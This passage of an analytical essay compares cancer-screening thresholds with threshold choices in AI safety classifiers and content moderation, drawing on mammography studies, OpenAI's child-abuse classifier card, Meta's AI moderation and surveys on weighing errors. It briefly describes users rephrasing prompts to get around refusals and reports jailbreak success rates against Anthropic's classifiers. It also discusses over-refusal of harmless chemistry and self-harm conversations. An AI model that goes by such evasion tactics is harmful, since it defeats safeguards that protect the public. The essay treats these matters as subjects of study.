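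The radiologists judged 2.26% of scans abnormal and caught 236 of the 315 cancers in their readings. From the suspicion marks, van der Waal and colleagues worked out what would have happened with a lower or higher threshold:

- If radiologists judged one percentage point more of the scans abnormal, they would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 scans.
- If they judged one point fewer abnormal, they would find 0.65 fewer.

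One percentage point is ten scans in 1,000. The extra ten would contain 0.29 cancers and 9.71 false alarms, or about 33 false alarms for each additional cancer. Removing ten would avoid about 14 false alarms for each cancer lost. Staying put therefore makes sense for someone who thinks a missed cancer is between 14 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm. (These are verdicts by one reader. Two radiologists read every Dutch scan and settle disagreements before the program calls a woman back.)

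The program called back 769 of the women and found cancer in 210, an average of fewer than three false alarms per cancer. Anyone who judged the next step by that average would underestimate its false alarms per cancer by a factor of more than ten. A safety team that reports precision over all its flags has the same problem, because overall precision is a poor guide to the extra flags a looser threshold would add.

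Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists are at the optimal point, because the curve of cancers found against scans judged abnormal bends most sharply just below where they are now. The bend shows where gains start to shrink, not whether the smaller gains are still worth having. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should want more call-backs, whatever the shape of the curve. The researchers acknowledge that the choice is ultimately a matter of policy.

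A better detector can find more cancers without calling back more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and called back slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so part of the difference may have other causes.

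### Why countries set different targets

Van der Waal and colleagues also collect call-back targets from other programs.

| | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, target for all screens together | below 2.5% | below 2.5% |
| UK, "achievable" level | below 7% | below 3% |
| European guidelines of 2006, "desirable" level | below 5% | below 3% |

For the United States, they cite no official target, only studies that disagree. One put the best rate at 12–14%. A later one, using Chicago-area data, put it at 7–9%, and a reply to that study argued for 3–4% at one center. Actual rates vary even more, ranging from 2.9% to 19.8% for first screens among European programs between 2013 and 2017.

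Part of the difference is medical, because at a first screen the radiologist has no earlier images and cannot tell a new lump from one that has been there for years. This is why British targets allow more than twice as many call-backs at first screens, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's data from five British screening services, the first reader wanted to call back 11.8% of women attending for the first time and 5.5% of women overall. Programs also differ in how common breast cancer is, how they train radiologists, and how long women wait between screens, which is two years in the Netherlands and three in the UK.

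Even after researchers adjusted the European rates for age, screening interval and the share of first screens, much of the variation remained. Programs also started with different call-back rates. The Dutch called back only about 1% of women until a 2005 simulation suggested that a few more call-backs would find cancers they were missing. The present limit of 2.5% comes largely from that study, whose recommended rate was about 2%. The Dutch target thus corrects for unusual caution about calling women back, and a country that had begun at 10% might have settled on a different target.

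The British practice of setting separate limits for first and later screens would suit safety systems. A single limit on false positives across all traffic encourages an operator to accept none on topics where harmful and harmless requests look alike. Separate limits for, say, chemistry questions and everyday chat would allow more false positives on the topic where the two are harder to tell apart.

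### One threshold for three machines

A threshold can fail for a group of patients even when everyone has the same disease. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms taken on Siemens, Philips and GE machines at six sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. They used the Youden index to choose one threshold for all the machines, then a separate one for each.

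| | All | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 130 | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Recall, single threshold of 23 | 83.8% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Scans flagged | 18.6% | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Separate threshold | – | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Recall, separate thresholds | 85.4% | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Scans flagged | 12.7% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

The AI gave much lower scores to scans from the Philips machine than to scans from the other two. Among cancers that radiologists had found, the median score was 28 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the others. A threshold of 23 was therefore too high for the Philips machine and too low for the others. Blum and colleagues suspect the AI was trained on too few Philips images, since its maker says most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

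Separate thresholds raised recall on the Philips machine by 11 points and removed about 1,300 false flags overall. The average and the worst group both improved because the single threshold had been producing needless false flags on the Siemens machine. A safety team that uses a 0.5 cutoff for every category may be able to make a similar gain without adding false flags.

The improvement in recall is less certain than the drop in flags. On the Philips machine, the AI caught 27 cancers instead of 23, out of only 35, and the 95% intervals for the two recalls overlap widely (60–90% and 48–81%). On the Siemens machine it caught two fewer, so the overall gain was two cancers. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same scans they used to measure the results, which tends to make separate thresholds look better than they are.

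Even with its own threshold, the Philips machine still had the lowest recall. Without AI, two radiologists and a consensus meeting had caught 33 of its 35 cancers. The program could have lowered the threshold further, since the AI was wrongly flagging 8% of healthy women's scans on that machine and 17% on the GE machine. That would not have improved the Youden index, because each percentage point of recall gained would have lowered specificity by more than a point. A rule based on the worst group's recall would have favored lowering it anyway. Nearly every site used the same machine throughout, so women at some sites would have had worse protection than women elsewhere, without knowing it or having any say.

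Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening program may have to stop using an AI on some machines. This option is missing from most arguments about average accuracy and worst-category recall, in which people assume that one classifier must cover everything. If a guard model cannot separate nerve-agent requests from ordinary chemistry at any threshold, its operator can send that topic to a specialized model or to human reviewers.

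Thresholds also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues tried a Google mammography system at 12 London screening sites, where it read scans without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds with data from around 2016. In late 2023 it would have called back 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, two or three times as many as the first human reader. The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks, which brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10%. One cause was a newer mammography machine, on which the AI's call-back rate was 10.9%, compared with 6.3% on the same maker's older model.

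Changing the AI's threshold also has less effect than it seems to when people make the final decision. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, let the same system replace one of two readers and had pairs of specialists settle the disputed cases. Before this review, the human reader and the AI had together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would otherwise have come to light only through symptoms between screens. After it, 8.8% were still flagged. The specialists had overruled the AI, often because earlier images made the scan look harmless. They also removed most of the false alarms. An operator who sends flagged items to reviewers should therefore measure recall after the review, because a lower threshold does not improve recall if reviewers dismiss the additional true cases it flags.

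### Who chooses the values

In the UK, several bodies share the decision. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on which diseases to screen for. Most of the NHS Breast Screening Programme's written standards have two levels, an "acceptable" minimum and a more demanding "achievable" level. Officials invited comments on a draft before the last major revision (PHE Screening, *Still time to have your say on revised NHS breast screening standards*, 2020).

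That revision lowered the acceptable call-back rate at first screens from below 10% to below 9%. According to the government's *Breast screening supporting information*, the new figure came from the lower quartile of services' results between 2016 and 2019. The limit therefore reflects what services were already achieving, not an estimate of how bad a false alarm or a missed cancer is. This method is practical because it sets achievable limits, but it would carry over any mistake that most services share. The Dutch target also did not come from asking women how many false alarms they would accept, although researchers have surveyed women on that question.

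A quality assurance service regularly reviews each screening service's data against the standards and takes part in meetings with its managers and funders, as *Breast screening screening office management* explains. The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023-24* (2026) publishes results in green where the programme met the achievable level, amber where it met only the acceptable level and red where it met neither. Officials can delay setting levels when the evidence is thin. For one measure of invitations, the *NHS Breast Screening Programme screening standards* explain how to collect the data but list both the acceptable and achievable levels as "to be set".

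Below the national level, thresholds also depend on local capacity. The team testing Google's system aimed for a call-back rate no more than two points above the first reader's, and for fewer than 2.5 times as many disputed cases as human readers produce. The second limit protects specialists' time and does not reflect how a woman would weigh a missed cancer against a needless visit.

Patients have the most influence when the decision is about one person. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues expect a doctor to recommend a biopsy at a lower risk for a man with young children who is afraid of missing a cancer than for an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a way to combine such preferences with expert rules. A guideline panel sets two thresholds. It recommends treatment above the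 higher one, advises against it below the lower one, and leaves the cases in between to the patient. A screening program can't adjust its threshold to each woman, because radiologists read all mammograms to one standard. A woman who disagrees with the standard can only decline the invitation or the follow-up tests.

### Where the analogy fails

A breast screening program's call-back target covers one disease, so nobody has to decide how many missed breast cancers would justify finding one more bowel cancer. A safety system whose categories share a false-positive budget makes that kind of trade-off all the time. Medicine therefore offers good methods for weighing a miss against a false alarm, but much less help in weighing one kind of miss against another. Breast screening does face a mild version of the problem, because some breast cancers are more dangerous than others. Kelly and colleagues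 reported recall separately by risk and found that the AI's advantage over the first reader was larger for higher-risk cancers (0.55 versus 0.44) than for lower-risk ones (0.53 versus 0.47).

Tumors also don't change their appearance to get past a radiologist, so a target based on a detection curve can last for decades. Van der Waal and colleagues found that the Dutch curve flattens between 2% and 3%, as it had in the 2005 study, even though digital images had replaced film and the two sets of data were more than 25 years apart. Users who want a forbidden answer, by contrast, rephrase their requests until one works and share what they learn. A curve measured before an attack spreads is a poor guide to the tradeoff afterwards, so a safety team has to keep measuring it.

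In medical screening, the same person is at risk from both a missed disease and a false alarm, whereas moderation often blocks one person to protect another. Asking people at what risk they would act gives a meaningful ratio between the harms of the two errors only because both could happen to them. A chatbot user who names an acceptable rate of false blocks is usually weighing their own convenience against a stranger's safety. The medical method fits best where the user is also the person at risk, as in conversations about self-harm or a profanity filter that people set for themselves, and worst for child abuse material, where the victim has no part in the conversation.

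Finally, screening programs learn what happened to the people they cleared. The British standards include expected rates of interval cancers, which appear between screens, and PHE Screening's *Consolidated breast screening standards published* (2017) reports a revision of these rates. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted 336 interval cancers among 115,973 women. A biopsy can also establish whether a woman called back has cancer, but a flagged message can usually be checked only against the opinion of another person or model. Nobody keeps a registry of what users did with the answers they got. An operator can have reviewers label a random sample of the messages the system let through, but if one message in 100,000 is a real weapons request, a sample of 100,000 will contain about one.

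## What is known about deployed systems

Companies that run safety systems publish much less about their performance than breast screening programs do, which report what they catch, what they miss and how often they raise false alarms. The companies' figures are mostly averages over every kind of content they handle. In November 2026, OpenAI gave unusually full information about one category when it released a model card for a new classifier of child abuse images (OpenAI, 2026). A model card describes a model's design, performance and limits.

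### A classifier for child abuse images

Many services compare uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that experts have confirmed. Fingerprints can't match a new image, so some services add a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that collects reports of such material. Vetted organizations can use the classifier for free.

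OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. If the old tool flags 1,000 images and 100 of them show abuse, the classifier flags 520 and still finds 100. Precision rises from 10% to 19%, and false flags fall from 900 to 420. Reducing false flags matters more here than it would for insults, because a flag may lead a stranger to look through a user's private photographs.

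This comparison can't measure recall, because nobody reviewed the images that both tools let through. Measuring recall takes a test set whose abusive images are already known. But precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic, according to the model card discussed in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free moderation software. According to the card, OpenAI also has not tested the classifier on video.

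Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, and each measured something different:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is precision at a strict threshold.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This is recall, for one type of image.

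The 72% and the 25% therefore don't mean that the classifier works three times as well at fal.

### The gap between groups of children

OpenAI also broke recall down by the estimated age, race and sex of the children. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children about two and a half to four times as often as images of children in the other groups. ROOST adds that performance was weaker on images of the youngest children.

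Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a serious concern about unequal protection, "if the test set is true to life". They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what a classifier responds to. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 images in the Black-tagged group, the standard error would be about five points, although the true uncertainty is greater if many images come from the same few cases.

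A tool with this problem could easily pass a recall floor set for the whole category. If 15% of the test images show Black children and recall on the rest is 88%, recall for the category is 84%, which passes a floor of 80%. The 48% figure has the same limitation, because two tools can find the same number of abusive images even if one finds fewer images of some children and more of others.

With OpenAI's reduction in flags, operators can either review about half as many images or lower the threshold, review as many as before and catch more abuse. Lowering the threshold would probably help Black children more than others, because the classifier now misses more of the images that show them, but that depends on how far below the threshold the missed images score. In the Swiss mammography data, a separate threshold for the Philips machine recovered some of the lost recall. A separate threshold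 for Black children is much harder to defend, because the system would have to predict each child's race before applying it.

Better training data would avoid that problem. Rodriguez and colleagues note that OpenAI depends on third-party data sets and that a classifier trained on Britain's national database of abuse images would probably perform differently. They want OpenAI to investigate what causes the gap and demonstrate improvement. Developers also use different methods. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse images from systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and explains that the two trade off precision and recall differently.

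Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers treat children more equally, because their makers haven't published comparable cards. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in those classifiers, given the record of other text and image filters. A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier for its 61.3% might therefore end up with one that is worse and undocumented. Such rejections also give companies a reason to publish nothing, since the first to disclose a gap gets the criticism.

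The praise for the card comes partly from people with a stake in it. Camille François, one of the assessment's five authors, works at ROOST, which had campaigned for such cards. OpenAI also launched the classifier with a connection to ROOST's review software. The assessment's main criticism is based on OpenAI's own numbers, though, so it doesn't depend on the authors' independence.

### Meta's "on average"

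Meta has been moving content review from people to AI. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of this work. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says Meta was aiming for AI to do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year.

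In November, Aisha Down of the Guardian reported that several Meta employees were worried about the company's push for AI content moderation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes her description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), the employees said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Human rights advocates have seen a steep rise in wrongly blocked accounts, according to ipress.ua's *Це справжній хаос*, a Ukrainian article on the same report.

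Meta replied with test results, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta said that "on average" its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules, and find 10% more real violations. Meta and the employees could both be right, as the table shows with invented numbers that fit both the 13% figure and the employees' complaint.

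| Posts in | Mistakes by humans | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 600 | −25% |
| Other languages | 200 | 270 | +35% |
| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

If real posts resemble the test posts, an average like Meta's means that switching to AI should reduce the total number of mistakes, which could spare a great many people on platforms of this size. The average can't show whom the remaining mistakes affect or how serious they are. A system could make 13% fewer mistakes by judging insults better while missing more threats.

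Meta's figures are also relative, so finding 10% more violations could mean that recall rose from 50% to 55% or from 80% to 88%. The human baseline is unclear too, since a reviewer who knows the local dialect and has ten minutes performs much better than one who has ten seconds and a translation.

People inside the company can see failures that a test set leaves out, but accounts from a handful of unnamed employees can't establish an error rate. These employees mostly hear about cases that went wrong, and their colleagues' layoffs may bias their view.

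An employee told the Guardian that automated systems can make mistakes at greater scale because they work faster than people, which would be a concern even if Meta's average were exactly right. The systems' mistakes can also be more concentrated. A thousand reviewers misread posts in different ways, so their mistakes are scattered, but a single model that misclassifies a phrase in one dialect may do so every time the phrase appears. The model could have the same error rate as the reviewers, but its errors would fall on one community, perhaps during an election there.

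Meta points out that people can appeal. Appeals can correct wrongful removals, but they usually don't catch violations that the system never flagged. They also work only if someone competent reads them, and one employee said that getting help with a complicated case had become much harder.

### Errors by language

Complaints about moderation outside English are much older than these AI systems. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an essay for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that the algorithms Meta used to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, made public.

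That phrase probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the algorithms deleted were nonviolent, which is a precision of 23%. It can't be a false-positive rate, as the literal wording implies, because the algorithms would then have deleted most harmless posts in Arabic, and Arabic speakers were using Facebook in huge numbers. If one post in 1,000 is terrorist content and the system catches 90% of it, precision falls to 23% when the system wrongly deletes only 0.3% of harmless posts.

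The number is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier was badly built than it sounds, but it is good evidence that the system harmed users. More than three-quarters of the people whose posts it deleted as terrorist content had not posted any. Journalists and activists who write about armed groups are especially likely to have posts wrongly deleted, because their posts contain the same names and images as terrorist content.

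Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in May 2021. BSR's 2022 report concluded that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. An average removal rate across languages can look reasonable even when too much is removed in one language and too little in another.

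OpenAI has published some results by language for the moderation model it released in 2024. *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* lists ten languages, including Vietnamese, Polish and Indonesian, in which the new model did better than the old one had done in English. That is a meaningful standard because English was the best-served language. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* also claims better accuracy "across forty languages", but accuracy in a language can improve and still fall short of the old model's accuracy in English. Arabic is not among the ten languages that met that standard. The scores by language are also weighted averages over harm categories, so a developer can learn from them that the model handles Polish well overall, but not whether it recognizes threats written in Polish.

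### Meta's decision to aim at grave violations

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company's automated scanning would focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting. It would also require much more confidence before taking content down. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the tradeoff was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

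Kaplan justified the change with an estimate that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. That is an average as well, and it is compatible with far worse results in one language. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 removals were Arabic posts and 77 of those were mistakes, while the error rate elsewhere was 10%. The overall rate would be 17%. (The leaked figure is several years older and covers only terrorist content, so this doesn't show that Arabic speakers fared so badly in 2024.)

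In principle, this follows the cost-ratio rule, since a missed insult does less damage than a missed recruitment video. Relying on reports is cruder. People can report an abusive message only after reading it, and in a private group whose members all enjoy the abuse, there may be nobody to report it.

Meta published its first results in May 2025. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta also estimates the share of Facebook views that are of violating content.

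| Type of content | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Meta called these increases small and said that most other problem areas had hardly changed. It attributed the first increase to a burst of violating posts in March, and the second partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Views of violent and graphic content rose by roughly a third. Each increase of 0.01 percentage points means 100,000 more such views per billion.

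These results fit the tradeoff that Zuckerberg described, but they aren't enough to measure it. Meta changed its written rules on hateful conduct at the same time, so some posts that had counted as violations no longer did, and no comparable platform kept the old system as a control. The drop in mistakes could also come from removing fewer posts. A company that removes half as many posts with the same precision makes half as many mistaken removals, without getting any better at telling good posts from bad ones. Judging the tradeoff would require the number of mistaken removals that Meta avoided and the number of violations it newly let through, for each category and language.

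### How AI developers separate the gravest categories

AI developers generally handle child abuse material separately from other harmful content. OpenAI's general moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it works only on text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says this model is no substitute for dedicated detection and recommends fingerprint matching, a specialized classifier, and human review of high-confidence or high-severity flags. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says the company has used such layers in its own services for some time, including a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. The AI video company Runway also uses a separate classifier. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says any violation in this category leads to a permanent ban and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities.

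This arrangement partly avoids the problem of a shared false-positive budget. If child abuse images have their own classifier and reviewers, the operator can lower that classifier's threshold without changing how it handles insults. The categories still draw on the same money, staff and user patience, but they no longer share a single score.

Performance may be another reason to give some risks their own classifier. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy, so a team can change the rules without retraining. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Collecting that many examples is difficult for a rare category.

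Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check requests and replies, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In testing, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around the model's refusals from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by about 24%.

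The 0.38 points are an average over all conversations. If 2% of them were about chemistry or biology and all of the extra refusals fell there, the classifiers would have blocked nearly one in five of those conversations. Similarly, performance in conversations about suicide and self-harm declined for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though their over-refusal was very low. A system card that reports refusals by category therefore also needs to report over-refusal on the matching harmless topics, or readers will see the benefit of a strict setting but not how many harmless requests it refuses.

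Developers also vary strictness over time. OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and more computing power for safety checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Starting strict makes sense while nobody knows how people will misuse a model. However, the false-positive rate and recall measured in the first weeks may both be higher than their later values.

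Smaller companies that use these tools often have to choose thresholds with little help. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks whether to allow an image that the system has flagged with a score below 50%, and whether to have zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors but some tolerance for other sexual or violent content. Another suggests that OpenAI publish the threshold behind each flag so that developers don't have to guess. The first developer is right to consider treating categories differently, but without a labeled sample of their own traffic, neither developer can tell what a threshold of 50% or 20% would catch.

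### Responses short of refusal

So far a flag has mostly meant a block. Several companies now use milder responses, which changes how many false flags are tolerable.

When someone tries to find child abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. It also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Researchers from the universities of Kent and Tasmania evaluated a trial of the deterrent messages.

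Two other responses pass the conversation to another model, for nearly opposite reasons. Anthropic hands it to a less capable model, so that a dangerous user gets less help and an innocent one still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model to give the user a better answer. A user wrongly flagged as distressed may face little more than a short delay.

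The cost-ratio rule shows what a milder response is worth. If a missed weapons request is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and blocking prevents all of the harm, the threshold for blocking is about 1%. Now add a handover to a weaker model, which prevents 60% of the harm and costs a harmless user a tenth as much as a block. With p for the probability of harm, the handover is better than a normal answer when

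60 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p),

or when p is above 0.17%. Blocking prevents the remaining 40% of the harm but costs a harmless user another 0.9, so it is better than the handover only when

40 × p > 0.9 × (1 − p),

or when p is above 2.2%.

| Probability of harm | Block or answer only | With the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17% | Answer | Answer |
| 0.17% to 1% | Answer | Weaker model |
| 1% to 2.2% | Block | Weaker model |
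| Above 2.2% | Block | Block |

The handover therefore adds some protection for requests that the operator would otherwise have answered in full, and gives some answer to people the operator would otherwise have blocked. How much it helps depends on the 60%, which is a guess and would be hard to measure. If the weaker model can give nearly the same dangerous help, the handover inconveniences innocent users while adding almost no protection.

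Severe responses need a higher threshold than mild ones, even within the same category. A wrongful report to the police for child abuse can ruin someone's life, so reporting a user requires far stronger evidence than warning them. In its guidance, OpenAI asks developers to have humans review serious flags, which allows a low threshold for looking at an image and a high one for accusing its owner.

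Graduated responses also make published recall harder to interpret. If a system blocks 70% of weapons requests and hands another 20% to a weaker model, its recall could be 70% or 90%, depending on whether the handoffs count as catches. If we guess that a handoff prevents 60% of the harm a request would cause, the system prevents 82% of the harm overall.

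## Surveys and public panels on how people weigh the two errors

The severity weights in the examples so far, such as 100 for a missed weapons request, are invented. Researchers have tried to get real ones by asking people. The clearest questions come from cancer screening and travel security, where researchers can tell respondents how many false alarms to expect. Surveys about moderation and chatbots rarely include that number.

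### How many false alarms people say they would accept

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues report a postal survey that asked 479 American women with no history of breast cancer how many false positives would be acceptable for each life that mammography saves. Of these women, 63% would tolerate 500 or more, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The researchers put the actual number between 30 and 200. Among the 76 women who had had a biopsy that found no cancer, 39% still accepted 10,000 or more.

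An answer of 10,000 can't be a considered ratio. The researchers assumed that screening 1,000 women for 12 years saves two to six lives. At 10,000 false alarms per life, each woman would have at least 20 false alarms in those 12 years, which is more than one at every annual screen. These women probably meant that no number of false alarms would put them off. That fits another answer, in which 62% did not want to take false positives into account at all when deciding about screening. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most of these women would accept more false alarms than they were getting, but it doesn't supply a cost ratio. (Almost all of them were white, and they were wealthier and better educated than average.)

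A later European experiment produced a much lower number. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports that over 60% of 1,018 women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about seven false alarms per cancer found. This doesn't conflict with the earlier figure of 500, because that figure counts false alarms per life saved, and accepting seven doesn't rule out accepting 70. But a policymaker who saw only one of these figures would draw a very different conclusion from one who saw only the other.

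People may also underestimate how much a false alarm would affect them. The same review cites European studies in which women who had a false alarm were still worse off psychologically three years later than women with clear results, although an American study found that the anxiety passed within a year.

Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, studied a case closer to moderation, in which false alarms mostly affect other people. They surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults about software that screens passengers for terrorists and serious criminals. Each person saw an example with 200 passengers, in which the software had flagged between one and 30 innocent people and up to four real threats. Respondents then chose between a statement that put catching criminals first, even if that meant more false alarms,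 and one that put innocent passengers' privacy first, even if that meant fewer alerts.

The researchers estimated from the answers that Finns would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). These rates are very high, since even a system with an error rate of 0.1% would flag an estimated 500,000 innocent people a year in the EU.

Most tellingly, the number of real threats in the example made no detectable difference to respondents' answers. Anyone weighing the two errors should accept more false alarms from software that catches four criminals than from software that catches none. The respondents seem to have been expressing a general attitude to security, so the 12.9% can't be used to work out how many false alarms they would accept for each criminal caught. That figure might also have been different if the examples had gone up to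 100 false alarms instead of 30.

Wernick and colleagues suspect that respondents thought of wrongful stops as something that happens to other people. Only 2.1% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The survey can't confirm the suspicion, but it is a serious worry for any poll about moderation, because a representative sample contains few of the people the errors harm most.

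### Removing posts

In at least one study of moderation, false alarms, meaning action against harmless posts, bothered people more than hate speech that the platform missed. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, showed 160 regular social media users hateful and harmless tweets, along with a fictional platform's decisions. Half of the participants could use any number to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed, so a decision that seemed twice as bad could get a number twice as large.

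Taken at face value, this would put the threshold for hate speech above 0.5. But people can disagree with a decision without being harmed by it. The participants were also ordinary users, who can easily imagine losing a post of their own, and they weren't selected for having been targeted by others.

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*. In late 2021, 2,564 Americans each judged 16 invented cases in which someone had posted misinformation. The cases varied in topic, in the account's history and reach, and in the harm that followed. Respondents decided whether to remove the posts and what to do about the account.

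| | Effect on removing posts | Effect on suspending the account |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm instead of none | +9 points | +19 points |
| Repeat offense instead of first | +4 points | +17 points |
| Holocaust denial instead of climate change denial | +13 points | +16 points |

One example of severe harm was a violent demonstration in which five people died. People chose to remove 58% of the posts denying climate change and 71% of those denying the Holocaust. Severity affected suspensions twice as much as removals, which somewhat supports matching the response to the harm.

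The nine points measure how many decisions changed when the harm became severe, not how much worse people thought the harm was, so they can't be used as a severity weight. Every post in the experiment was false or misleading, and the researchers specified what it had caused, so participants never had to risk removing an accurate post. The experiment therefore measures what people want the rules to forbid, but provides little evidence about how often they would accept a system misapplying them.

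The wording of the question also matters a great deal. When Kozyreva and colleagues asked the same people to choose in the abstract, 47% put freedom of expression ahead of stopping disinformation, yet on every topic most decisions were to remove the posts. *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an essay from the free-speech group FIRE, cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 55% of Americans supported government restrictions on false information online, even if this meant some loss of free expression. In FIRE's own poll of May 2025, 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics and 41% prioritized protecting people from misinformation. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the questions also differ.

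Political disagreement varies with the type of content. Republicans in the 2021 experiment removed fewer posts than Democrats on every topic, though most Republicans still removed Holocaust denial. *Illusory interparty disagreement*, an experiment with 3,357 Americans, found that supporters of the two parties largely agree on which hate speech to remove but don't realize it. For misleading news, *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) found no consensus on what platforms should do about many articles.

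Platforms could get around such disagreement by letting users choose for themselves. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a survey of 983 American internet users in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting for hate speech to a platform-wide one. Personal settings work for content that harms only its reader, but they can't protect someone from a threat that other people read and act on.

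### Refusals by chatbots

Recent polls about chatbots mostly measure worry. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Hayes, Chan and Ross, 2026) surveyed 1,454 people and found that each major risk on its list concerned more than 70% of them. Misinformation came first at 81%, and harmful behaviors were at 73%. These figures are too close together for an operator to derive severity weights from them, and anyone who tried would rank misinformation above harmful behavior. The headline of Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes the usual problem with questions that don't mention trade-offs.

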